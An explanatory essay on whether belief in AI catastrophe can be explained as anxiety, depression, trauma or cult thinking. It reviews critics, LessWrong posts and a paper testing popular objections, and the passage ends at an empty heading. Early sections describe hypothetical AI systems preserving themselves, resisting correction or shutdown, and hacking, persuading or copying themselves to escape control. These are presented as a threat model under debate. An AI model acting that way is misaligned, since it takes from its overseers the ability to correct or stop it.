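# Explaining belief in AI catastrophe as anxiety, depression or cult psychology

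## What is being argued about

AI doom belief is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence has a substantial chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. Some of the people who build AI hold it, as do many others. Critics often dispute the reasoning behind the belief, but some instead describe the believers as anxious, depressed, traumatized, paranoid or caught in a cult. This is usually called pathologizing, which means describing a belief, or the person who holds it, in terms of mental disorder or dysfunction. Opponents of pathologizing argue that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true.

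In a typical exchange from September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Within days Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, told a defense industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop," according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In a Chinese account of the speech, 杨's *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*, Michael traces the worry to fear of data centers and of change. Michael also gave a reason for calm, that markets, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could contain the harms. But the "doom loop" remark is about Coxon and people like Coxon, and has no bearing on whether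 anyone could control a superintelligent machine.

### The argument itself

What would an answer to Coxon have to deal with? Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the case for catastrophe as it appears in the work of Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others. Boiled down, it runs like this:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in almost every domain, and perhaps quickly, because a system that can improve itself may also get better at improving itself.
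2. People find it very hard to specify exactly what they want, so the goals of such a system may differ from theirs.
3. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to reach it if it stays switched on, keeps that goal intact and gathers resources. A capable system will therefore tend to do these things.
4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system or shut it down, it is likely to resist.
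5. If the system is far more capable than they are, its resistance will succeed, and humanity may lose control for good or die out.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the runaway self-improvement in the first premise. The usual illustration of the second is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat. Bostrom calls the third instrumental convergence. Every step contains a "may" or a "likely," so the conclusion is a probability. People in the field call a person's estimate of that probability their p(doom), and two people can accept all five steps and still have very different estimates.

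Swoboda and colleagues describe another route to disaster, in which people misuse AI, so the AI needs no goals of its own. Their example is a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Belief in AI doom can rest on either route, though more of the literature is about systems that escape control.

Several well-known critics have rejected the five-step argument by denying one of its steps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which amounts to denying that its goals would diverge from ours. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he later came to see an existential threat, mainly from malicious use. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded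 to the idea of a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer by advising people not to build one.

The two kinds of reply can appear in the same piece of writing. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) says that Coxon is "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory" and that people who push doom narratives live in bubbles. Hamiel also objects that Coxon's confidence depends on a fast takeoff through recursive self-improvement, for which Hamiel sees no evidence today. Hamiel tells readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, and complains that the answer is usually that a very powerful AI would figure it out. These objections need an answer even without the insults. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the same month that AI would probably take over more and more of the work of developing itself within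 a few years. Hamiel and Pachocki can argue about that with evidence, without bringing up each other's mental health.

### How the popular objections fare

Most public criticism of AI doom belief is not psychological. Swoboda and colleagues took three recurring objections from interviews and opinion pieces, rewrote each as premises and a conclusion, and tested the premises. They did not claim to reproduce any one critic's exact view.

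The Distraction Argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI does now. Lennard (2026) makes this case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, naming data centers and AI weapons as the neglected harms. Extinction talk is said to have four effects: it feeds hype and investment, it lets tech executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, it allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for the future too. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk is the cause, and whether it would crowd out present concerns. The causal claim is weak. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives in tobacco and energy dominated policy debates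 by playing dangers down. On legislation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk that same month. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they grant that some trade-offs could exist.

That evidence is now about two years old, and the politics have changed. After Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. But complaints about AI's present effects continue. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of at least 75 data center projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

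According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI becomes dangerous through human failings such as carelessness, greed, bad regulation or gullibility about hype. We have reason to work on those failings anyway, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the role of human failings is an important truth about many AI risks, but they reject the conclusion. People can work on both, and finding out which failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios. The premise that human frailty is necessary for any AI catastrophe also becomes true by definition, and therefore uninformative, if a critic traces every technological harm back to some human failing. And people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about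 AI risk, and Yann LeCun, the former AI chief at Meta, disagree so widely that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, humanity will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. It can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources the machine needs, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints are unlikely to work once a superintelligence exists, since it could hack, persuade people, and copy itself to other machines. They find not building one more promising, but that depends on people recognizing a dangerous system in advance and then cooperating. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for in 2023.

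The paper is weakest in its treatment of the later checkpoints. It relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. A critic who doubts that any machine will have such powers, or that intelligence gives that much control over the physical world, will think the reply assumes what it needed to show.

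Only the checkpoints argument contradicts a step in the case for catastrophe. The other two are about where to put attention and money, and both could be right even if AI later kills everyone. So an objection can avoid psychology without rebutting the case for catastrophe. Still, someone could write out and check all three, unlike the doom loop remark.

### Argument and testimony

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute. His affiliation is a reason to read the paper carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the paper's premises are sound, which anyone can check.

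Testimony is a person's statement that something is so, which others may count as evidence because they trust that person's judgment. Much of the public case for AI catastrophe takes this form. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent (Fortune, 2026). Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate. A reader who becomes more worried on seeing those figures has decided that Hubinger and Hinton are probably good judges, rather than followed an argument from its premises.

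That makes facts about the speaker relevant in a new way. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any equity would have vested. Coxon mentioned this to show that there was no longer anything to gain from talking up the company. By contrast, Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that being in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. If interests matter, so do those of Michael, whose department was in court with Anthropic at the time.

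Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, gives the most careful treatment of Coxon, despite thinking the prediction that the human species will be gone in five years is absurd. Marcus says that about three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic put Coxon in a position to report what people there are thinking, but considers the prediction itself speculation. Marcus also rejects the attacks on Coxon's character, including a claim, made without real evidence, that Coxon was a Democratic operative.

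A person's state of mind is another of these facts about witnesses. If fear had warped Hubinger's judgment (nothing suggests it has), his 10 percent estimate would deserve less weight, but that would not count against the five premises.

### Who counts as a "doomer"

People who believe in AI doom are commonly called "doomers," and many of them dislike the name. TechTarget found that it is more often an insult than a name people choose for themselves. It has also become a political term. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." One problem with the word is that it treats a conclusion someone has reached as a trait they have, which makes a psychological explanation seem natural before anyone has offered one.

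The term "doomer" is also vague. An explainer called *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it from people who think it highly probable, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is far from near-certainty. People also differ on which outcomes count as doom. Hamiel, who calls Coxon's claim preposterous, accepts that his own p(doom) is above zero if disempowerment counts. Anyone proposing a theory about the psychology of doomers has to specify which of these people it covers.

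### Cause, distress and disorder

What causes a belief can differ from what justifies it. Hamiel thinks that films about killer robots leave viewers with an inflated sense of the danger. If someone saw such a film at twelve and read Bostrom at thirty, the film may be why they picked up the book, and perhaps why they were ready to believe it, but whether they are justified depends on the reasoning in the book and how well they have weighed it. The same goes for whole populations. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an "availability cascade" from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein to explain how Coxon's post passed 100 million views when similar warnings had not. In a cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep running into it. This can happen to a true warning as easily as to a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence either way. Whether a bad cause can ever count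 against a belief is a harder question, and accusations of the genetic fallacy or of "Bulverism" depend on the answer.

A belief is also different from the distress that may come with it, and distress is different from a clinical disorder. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent may sleep soundly, while someone who puts it at 1 percent lies awake. The Decoder reported messages from the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, in which members described months of grief and trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. Their suffering is real, but to diagnose a disorder, a clinician would have to assess how long the symptoms last, how badly they interfere with a person's life and what else might explain them.

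Critics who connect belief, distress and disorder are making three separate claims, often together.

One claim is that distress produces the belief, because people who are already frightened or miserable find catastrophe easy to believe in. Michael's remark about fear of change is an example. If the claim is right, the distress should come before the belief, and the belief should weaken as the person recovers.

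Another claim is that the belief produces distress. In *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun told Axios that a small proportion of high school students were "kind of depressed," and the article links this to talk of extinction. *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) covers the same interview but links it to warnings about jobs, so it is unclear which belief is supposed to cause the distress. If the claim is right, the distress should follow the belief, in people who were fine before. This may be a good reason to take care over how one talks to teenagers, but it is no reason to think the belief false, since accurate bad news upsets people too.

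The last claim is that the belief is itself a symptom, as a delusion can be a symptom of psychosis. Hamiel's "AI psychosis factory" uses the same vocabulary, though as mockery rather than diagnosis. Taken literally, the claim is much the strongest of the three, because it implies that the person has a disorder, that they should show other signs of it, and that evidence would do little to change their mind.

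A survey that found people worried about AI catastrophe to be more anxious than average would fit all of these claims. It would also fit a fourth possibility, that something else, such as regularly reading bad news, contributes to both the worry and the anxiety.

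## The view that fear of AI catastrophe is a symptom of anxiety, depression or paranoia

The fullest statement of this view appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI catastrophe for years and many expect one. *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* begins with negativity bias, the human tendency to notice bad news more than good and to feel a loss more than an equal gain. The author thinks this bias probably evolved because ancestors who watched anxiously for predators, food shortages and rival groups were more likely to survive, and that people now direct it at AI. Everyone has the bias, but the author suspects that those who come to believe a machine will enslave or exterminate humanity are also predisposed to paranoia, obsession or worst-case thinking.

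The author then matches features of AI doom belief with psychiatric conditions:

| Condition | Matching feature of AI doom belief | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Paranoid personality disorder, persecutory delusions | Seeing AI as a malevolent force waiting to betray humanity | A comparison with Cold War fears of hidden surveillance |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder | Being unable to stop thinking about the worst case | Unsourced examples of extreme behavior, such as hoarding supplies and compulsively reading AI news |
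| Schizotypal personality disorder, paranoid schizophrenia | Treating AI as a godlike power that will punish or transform humanity | A comparison with religious beliefs about the end of the world |
| Bipolar mania, some psychotic episodes | Seeing oneself as a prophet with a unique role in warning others | The remark that grandiosity is common in these conditions |

The author cites no study and describes no patient to support the last column in any of the four rows. The author accuses Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark of alarmism, but does not suggest that any of them has a disorder.

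Obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety disorder are the most believable matches. Obsessive-compulsive disorder involves intrusive thoughts and repeated acts meant to relieve them. Generalized anxiety disorder is excessive worry that a person struggles to control for months on end. Either can focus on AI as easily as on any other subject, and the author describes a plausible loop in which dwelling on the threat makes it seem more real and more inevitable. But this match is about how someone holds the belief. A person who checks the stove thirty times before leaving home has a problem, even though they are right that stoves can start fires.

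Some of the author's practical advice, such as limiting worry about AI to 15 to 30 minutes a day, would suit a person in that state. The author's riskier advice is to consider the psychological state of prominent voices in the field, and to avoid forums where apocalyptic scenarios circulate, however technically sophisticated they are. Someone who followed all of this might well feel better, but would no longer encounter the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

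The comparison with paranoia fits the belief that AI will be malicious, which the best-known believers in catastrophe don't hold. Instrumental convergence, the third step in the case for catastrophe, doesn't require malice. The author is right that people project human motives onto machines, and anyone who thinks AI will hate us may be doing that. The author's more promising suggestion, in the same passage, is that people with a strong need for control or a low tolerance for uncertainty find the idea of autonomous AI especially hard to bear. Psychologists could test this, since they can already measure tolerance for uncertainty.

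Hamiel makes much the same complaint about the godlike machine, but without the psychiatry, calling an AI that just figures out how to kill everyone "magic, not technology." A believer can try to answer that complaint by describing a mechanism, but has no comparable way to answer the suggestion that they have schizotypal personality disorder, a lasting pattern of odd beliefs, unusual perceptions and discomfort in close relationships. The match with mania is the weakest of the four, because a manic episode is a distinct period of elevated or irritable mood and unusual energy, which doesn't describe someone who has been giving the same warning for twenty years.

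The author accepts that many people who fear AI catastrophe have no clinical condition, and attributes their fears to general pessimism, since many of them are also anxious about climate change, economic collapse and social decay. Those other worries could be a sign of temperament, or they could arise because people who think carefully about one large risk go on to think about others.

### Which fears count as rational

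The author treats only extreme fears about AI as symptoms. He or she considers worry about biased systems, lost jobs and military uses rational, as was the fear of nuclear war, and ends the essay by granting that some dangers from AI deserve serious attention. The author gives two reasons for setting the extreme fears apart. The first is that nuclear weapons visibly existed, while a superintelligent machine is hypothetical. The second is that earlier alarms about technology, from the Luddites' fear of industrial machinery to warnings about cloning and early computers, mostly turned out to be overblown.

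Both are arguments about AI and should be answered as such. The first would have ruled out some good warnings. Nobody had built an atomic bomb in 1939 either, when Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that one might be possible. The second is stronger, because a long run of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one, although people can only look back on alarms that humanity survived.

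Neither argument depends on anyone's state of mind. An illustrator might lie awake every night worrying that AI will take her work, while an engineer puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent and sleeps well. By the author's standards, the illustrator has a rational concern and the engineer has an extreme one, even though only the illustrator is suffering. The author distinguishes the two fears by how likely each event seems, then uses psychology to explain the fears already judged exaggerated.

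A reply by Eleanor Konik, who is not an AI doomer "by any stretch of the imagination," makes the distinction harder to draw. Konik argues that societies do collapse, as Rome and the Maya did, and that the chance of collapse is separate from the chance of extinction. Konik imagines AI disrupting American politics just badly enough that the United States stops protecting shipping from pirates. Trade shrinks, supply chains fail and a great many people suffer, all without the AI needing to be particularly smart. Konik presents this scenario as reasonable to imagine, not as a prediction, but it is a catastrophe that consists entirely of the mundane problems the author classes as rational concerns.

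### The PauseAI screenshots

In 2023 or 2024, an X user called Angantýr posted screenshots from the PauseAI Discord server that show several distressed believers, whereas the LessWrong essay includes no actual ones. Some members described grief and sleeplessness, one wrote of six months of panic "to save my family," and another said they were very anxious and borderline depressed. Angantýr denied mocking them and called them victims of a "malicious ideology."

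The Decoder reported responses from two prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and François Chollet, then at Google. LeCun called the doomsayers "apocalyptic cults" and wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up, awaiting their fate." He thinks people who know technology look for technical solutions, or at least hope for them, while most others feel powerless and sometimes angry or depressed. The charge of giving up fits members of a campaign group poorly, though LeCun added that some people turn to regulation or to halting progress, which he considers impractical. He also said that a risk should not be dismissed just because it causes fear, since fear can focus people on finding a solution.

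Chollet described hearing from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped saving because they expected AI to bring an age of abundance. As far as anyone can tell, the people in this second group were not frightened or depressed, yet they made the same reckless decision. The pessimists' decision may therefore come from certainty that everything is about to change, even though it looks like despair.

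LeCun and Chollet mostly claim that the message makes people depressed, while the LessWrong author claims that people already disposed to paranoia or anxiety are the ones who believe it. Chollet's version even seems to exclude a predisposition, since he thinks doom talk drives *normal* people to crazy beliefs and behavior. Both claims could be true of the same person, if someone prone to worry picks up the belief and then gets much worse. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and the screenshots fit LeCun and Chollet's claim better. The member who could not sleep wrote of being "stressed by this future," which attributes the stress to the belief. However, people can be wrong about why they feel bad, and a depressed person may look for something to be depressed about.

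LeCun came closest to the LessWrong author's view when he complained that "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" fund a small number of radicals who have major influence on policymakers. He presented fear as the motive for political action, but he didn't say that the donors were frightened before they heard about AI.

LeCun's remark in May 2026 about depressed high school students is also a claim about how the message affects people. Angelo notes that there is no research on how the warnings about jobs affect them.

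### From patients to whole societies

Two essays from 2026 apply the idea to society as a whole. In one of them, *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, Gilman (2026) quotes a clinical definition of a disorder as a disturbance of thinking, emotion or behavior that causes severe distress or impairment, and finds it a strikingly apt description of how society now deals with claims about the future. Gilman argues that people no longer agree on what would entitle anyone to make such claims. The essay takes no side on p(doom), and its examples include both Elon Musk's forecasts of enormous economic growth and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings of annihilation. If society has this disorder, the optimists have it too, so it can't explain why the pessimists in particular would be wrong.

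The other essay, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), presents tales of AI grabbing resources and manipulating people as revealing more about us than about language models. It opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience how GPT-4, unable to solve CAPTCHAs, went to a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Harari may well have told that story because it is frightening, but whether it is misleading depends on what GPT-4 did and how much the testers helped it.

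A psychological explanation need not involve illness. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng attributes warnings of extinction from people who know a lot about AI mainly to incentives. Scary technology attracts investors, and regulation can hold back competitors. Ng has also seen people make a mild warning, get some attention or praise for it, and become more alarmist over time. He says commitment and consistency bias, the pressure to stay consistent with what they have already said, then leads them to continue.

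This explanation covers different people from the LessWrong author's. It might account for an executive with a product to sell, but it doesn't explain an anonymous PauseAI member who can't eat and who gains neither money nor fame. Ng is also more cautious about using it. He says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about substance ultimately matter most.

### The argument in premises

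Put as an argument, the symptom view looks like this, where X is anxiety, depression, paranoia or something similar:

1. People who believe in AI doom show X.
2. X makes threats seem larger than they are.
3. Therefore the belief reflects X and not the world.

The first premise covers many people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading AI researchers who routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or far higher. According to Fortune (2026), people more senior than Jacob Coxon had given some version of his warning at least four times since 2023, and Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 was nearly identical. None of the critics in this section offers evidence that these researchers are unusually anxious or depressed. The screenshots aren't such evidence, because members who were sleeping well had no reason to post about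 it. Angantýr was also trying to show the harm that doom talk does, and so had good reason to pick the most distressed messages.

The argument is also circular. The LessWrong author's main evidence that believers are paranoid is that they think AI will turn on humanity, and the paranoia is then supposed to explain why they think so. Anyone could use this method against any warning. An engineer who says a bridge is about to fall could be called a catastrophizer, with the warning as the only evidence. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to measure anxiety, depression or paranoia without mentioning AI and then see whether believers score higher. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of attitudes in the United States, at least has the right form, since it compares people's views of AI with separate measures of neuroticism and loneliness.

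Even an accurate description of a believer may show only a resemblance to mental illness. Months of poor sleep and trouble concentrating are typical of an anxiety disorder, but also of people who have had terrible news. A delusion, in the clinical sense, is a belief that stays fixed whatever the evidence. One of the PauseAI members reminded the others that they had only expert opinion to go on, and that "experts are wrong all the time." This is only one message, but people with a delusion don't usually offer reasons to doubt it.

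The second premise is better supported. Anxious people tend to overestimate how likely bad things are, and therapists often treat anxiety by having patients check their predictions against what happens. A critic also doesn't need to show that anyone is ill. *Paranoia*, a clinical reference entry by Gary, Richey and Walsh, describes paranoia as a way of thinking about threats that is strongly influenced by anxiety and fear, and places it on a continuum from normal experience grounded in reality to delusion. A slightly anxious person might therefore slightly overestimate a danger. But where someone belongs on that continuum depends partly on whether the threat is real, so a clinician would have to learn something about AI to place an AI researcher on it.

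The premise also fits some of these conditions better than others, and it fits anxiety best. LeCun describes depression as making people give up, which affects how they respond to a threat rather than how big they think it is. Paranoia could increase or reduce fear of AI, because someone who distrusts everybody's motives might fear AI or might decide that the extinction warnings are a plot by AI companies to raise money.

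Hamiel thinks that believers latch onto minuscule probabilities and exaggerate them, which people can do without having a disorder. Hamiel's example comes from RAND, a think tank, where researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI could definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but reported that they "could not rule out the possibility." The sentence Hamiel quotes contains no number, so "minuscule" is Hamiel's own estimate.

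If anxiety exaggerates someone's p(doom), the size of the exaggeration matters. An estimate of 10 percent should be corrected to 5 percent if anxiety doubled it, and to 1 percent if anxiety multiplied it by ten. Even 1 percent is alarming when the outcome is the death of everyone. A critic who thinks the risk is too small to worry about has to show that anxiety inflated the estimate far more than tenfold, or give reasons for thinking AI is safe.

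The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises in any case, because a belief can reflect both the believer's state of mind and the world. In the evolutionary story that opens the LessWrong essay, nervous ancestors survived because there really were predators. They raised many false alarms, and would have been right to run even at some of those. For the belief to reflect only the believer's state of mind, believers would have to hold it regardless of what happened in AI.

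Opinion about AI changes too quickly for fear of it to usually be a symptom of anxiety, depression or paranoia. Angelo cites a Gallup poll in which 31 percent of Americans aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI's development, up from 22 percent a year earlier. That figure combines fear with anger and doesn't measure fear of extinction. But a generation's personality doesn't change in a year, so events or news coverage of them more likely caused the rise.

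Even so, temperament may well explain some of the variation in p(doom) estimates. Nobody can calculate the probability of an unprecedented event from past frequencies, so every estimate involves a good deal of judgment. Researchers who have read the same papers and used the same systems still give very different figures. If temperament explains part of the difference, a worried person's 20 percent should perhaps count as a little less, and a cheerful person's 0.1 percent as a little more. The right adjustment is unknown, and estimating it would require anxiety scores and p(doom) estimates from people who know the field equally well, preferably before and after some of them were treated for anxiety.

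## The view that trauma and fear distort a concern that may still be real

Some people who take the danger from AI seriously also think fear has distorted how they and their friends see it. The view's main author, who writes on LessWrong as Valentine, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. CFAR, which had split off from an institute that researches AI risk, ran workshops on clear thinking. Valentine left in 2018, and says he realized in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug."

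Valentine thinks AI poses a real problem. He also thinks many of the people working on that problem are too frightened to judge how bad it is or what to do about it.

### Fear as an addiction

In November 2022 Valentine posted *Here's the exit*, addressed to people in the state he had been in around 2015 and 2016. In those years everything at CFAR felt epic to him, and even what to do with the garbage at a workshop seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive. Getting out took a breakdown that brought him close to suicide. He describes the trap as an addiction, which works roughly like this:

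1. A person carries a pain that feels unbearable and has nothing to do with AI.
2. They look for something absorbing enough to drown it out. An alcoholic uses drink, and the people Valentine has in mind use intense thinking about the end of the world.
3. The thinking sets off the body's fight-or-flight response. The person takes this as a measure of how bad the AI situation is, and when they catch a glimpse of the original pain, they assume that it is about AI too.
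4. Since they have done nothing about the pain, it comes back, and they reach for the same relief. Eventually they do this automatically.
5. Frightened people alarm each other, so the most alarming ideas spread best.

Valentine's remedy is to "get sober," which means feeling the fear in one's body instead of thinking about AI to escape it. When a thought about AI arises, the person pauses, pays attention to their breathing for a few seconds, and then resumes what they were doing. Valentine warns that this is slow and feels like withdrawal, and he recommends doing it kindly and a little at a time. He says that only people who have sobered up can do anything useful about AI.

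None of the five steps requires AI to be harmless. Valentine says the reasoning about races between AI developers, or about intelligent machines with alien goals, might be "perfectly correct" and still serve as the drug.

Several readers replied that they had no such experience. One wrote that their inner life was nothing like this, "not even a little," and that they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Another worried that being so calm meant they didn't really believe in the danger, but when they tried picturing the catastrophe, they felt a sort of meditative sadness. Valentine answered that he hadn't written the post for people like the first reader. That would be a reasonable answer if he were only offering help, but he also tells anyone who feels stressed about AI that they are hallucinating. These readers show that a person can hold the belief without the addiction he describes.

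Other readers recognized themselves in the post. One said it would have been tremendously good advice for their former self, but that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Valentine still thinks so too. If distress had produced the belief, it should have weakened as these people recovered, yet in both cases it survived in some form. Two cases don't prove much, but they make it harder to cite his story as evidence against AI doom belief.

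Valentine claims that stress is a sign of hallucination. He argues that if someone's body is in a state of emergency but their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they aren't perceiving reality accurately. A reader offered the counterexample of a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days unless they open a door with a five-digit combination lock. Trying every code at one per second would take almost 28 hours, so the prisoner's survival doesn't depend on any particular minute, but they would be right to feel some urgency. Someone else defended the rule by pointing out that a pounding heart helps against an attacker but not against a lock. That is a good reason for the prisoner to stay calm, but one who panics anyway is only likely to make bad decisions and isn't wrong about the danger, because the door really is locked.

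Critics also complained that the account fits any cause people care about. You could tell a Red Sox fan that they are addicted to the suffering, that their body wants them to stop, and that any objection they raise comes from the addiction. Valentine does something close to this when he imagines a reader asking about the real AI problem and replies that the need for an answer comes from the addiction. One reader knew two people whose despair about the environment seemed to camouflage ordinary anxiety. Their cases fit the mechanism well, but the environment is still a real problem. If the mechanism can involve any cause, finding it in someone doesn't show whether their cause deserves the worry. When challenged on the post's rigor, Valentine said he wrote it to offer trapped people a way out and didn't care about the forum's usual standards of argument for this piece.

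The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that decisions driven by deep fear are often counterproductive, and had defused his own annoyance at the post by paying attention to his body. But he disagreed that people must get sober before they can help. He thinks that people at every stage of coming to terms with their emotions have done almost all of the good and important work in history, and that telling them to process their trauma first could become an obsession of its own. Valentine replied that people don't need to heal every trauma, only to see through this particular illusion, but Ngo disagreed with that too.

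Sobriety could also turn into conformity. One reader noticed that people who have been through psychosis or taken high doses of psychedelics find it easier to take extreme AI scenarios seriously, because they have already stopped trusting that reality is stable. The reader admitted that this might sound like a point against AI risk, since such people also pick up plenty of false beliefs. But most of us may be too confident that the world can't change very much. If so, someone who calms down by going back to what everybody else thinks will feel better but be wrong. Valentine said he meant giving up one specific drug and didn't want to send people back to mainstream opinion.

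### The early-trauma hypothesis

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, which Valentine posted in mid-2025, is gentler and suggests where the pain comes from. His parents had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Maya calendar, and his father thought that people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine suspects that the cause is earlier. Suppose, he writes, that lots of very smart people have "preverbal trauma," such as from a mother not holding her baby, before the baby had any concept of mothers, objects or time. The adult wouldn't experience this as a memory, but it would affect how the whole world looked to them.

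A baby can only ask for comfort by crying. Valentine describes a traumatized infant inside the adult that cries by making the world look horrifying and uses the adult's intelligence to explain the horror to other people. When they agree, the infant feels heard, but nobody has held it, so it cries louder. From the outside, the community seems to be talking itself into an ever darker view of its prospects. Valentine recalls explaining at a retreat, probably in 2015, that humanity was ignoring its real problems. A facilitator who hadn't understood all of it said that he seemed upset and offered him a hug, and he started crying.

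Valentine thinks people can project in this way onto real problems, which makes the projection hard to notice. Someone who hears that their fear may come from childhood is likely to take this as a claim that AI isn't dangerous, and to reply with reasons why it is. Those reasons may all be correct and still not address where the fear comes from. He compares this to having a panic attack in a burning building. Proving that the building is on fire doesn't relieve the panic, and the panic makes it harder to get out.

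But if good arguments for the danger don't count against the hypothesis, it's hard to see what would. Valentine admits that people without the problem might struggle to show they don't have it, and says that anyone who is really sure about AI can sensibly ignore the idea as a "hard-to-falsify distraction." Several replies ran into this difficulty. One commenter claimed to be grimmer and more traumatized than most people on the forum, but expected powerful AI much later than they did. Another had had an anxiety disorder all their life and wasn't that worried about AI. Valentine answered the first that most trauma doesn't turn people into alcoholics either, and that it takes the right combination of trauma, coping habits and opportunities. This is reasonable as psychology, but it means that a traumatized person who isn't worried doesn't count against the hypothesis, and he had already said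 in 2022 that he wasn't writing about calm believers.

Trauma is an especially implausible explanation for why so many researchers agree that AI is dangerous. One commenter wrote that the danger of building a superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behavior doesn't depend on whether anyone held Geoffrey Hinton or Stuart Russell as a baby. For trauma to explain the agreement, it would have to distort many accomplished people's judgment about AI but not about the subjects where they have already proved themselves. Valentine called the comment a slight misreading. He put the chance that AI risk is all projection at "nonzero, but close to zero," and said his best guess was that the degree of doom is "exaggerated but not fabricated."

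This is a much more modest claim, and it doesn't depend on the example of the infant. Valentine explained that trauma was only one example of how people could come to fixate on doom for reasons unrelated to its truth. Another commenter, Nate Showell, suggested that the end of the world gives people an excuse to ignore overdue bills and dirty dishes, which hardly matter by comparison. The commenter with the longer timelines suspected loneliness, since people who work on something that most of the world ignores can at least find company in a shared fear.

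Valentine's approach of asking what might have distorted a claim is most reasonable when there is only testimony and no argument to examine. One commenter believed that a single clever insight might close half the remaining distance to human-level AI, but refused to name it in case someone built it. Valentine replied that he couldn't tell an honest report of a good model from an idea that spreads because it is frightening, so he filed the claim under "Well, maybe" and mostly ignored it.

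Valentine doesn't estimate how large the exaggeration is, but he argues that if terror distorts the analysis itself, people may have to deal with the terror before they can tell what is real. A commenter replied that many people put the chance of doom within ten years at 5 to 20 percent, and that discarding some of the arguments as products of terror wouldn't much change what they should do.

Another commenter thought people could check for distortion right away by comparing how much attention a subject gets with how much it matters. In this commenter's view, predicting when powerful AI will arrive matters less to strategy than to people's emotions, while the reverse is true of interpretability, the technical work of finding out what goes on inside AI models. A community driven by fear would therefore likely spend too much time on predictions. The commenter guessed that Valentine's description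 fit a majority of people in AI safety and was basically wrong about the rest. This is one person's impression, but someone could test it by counting posts and working hours.

### The 2028 test

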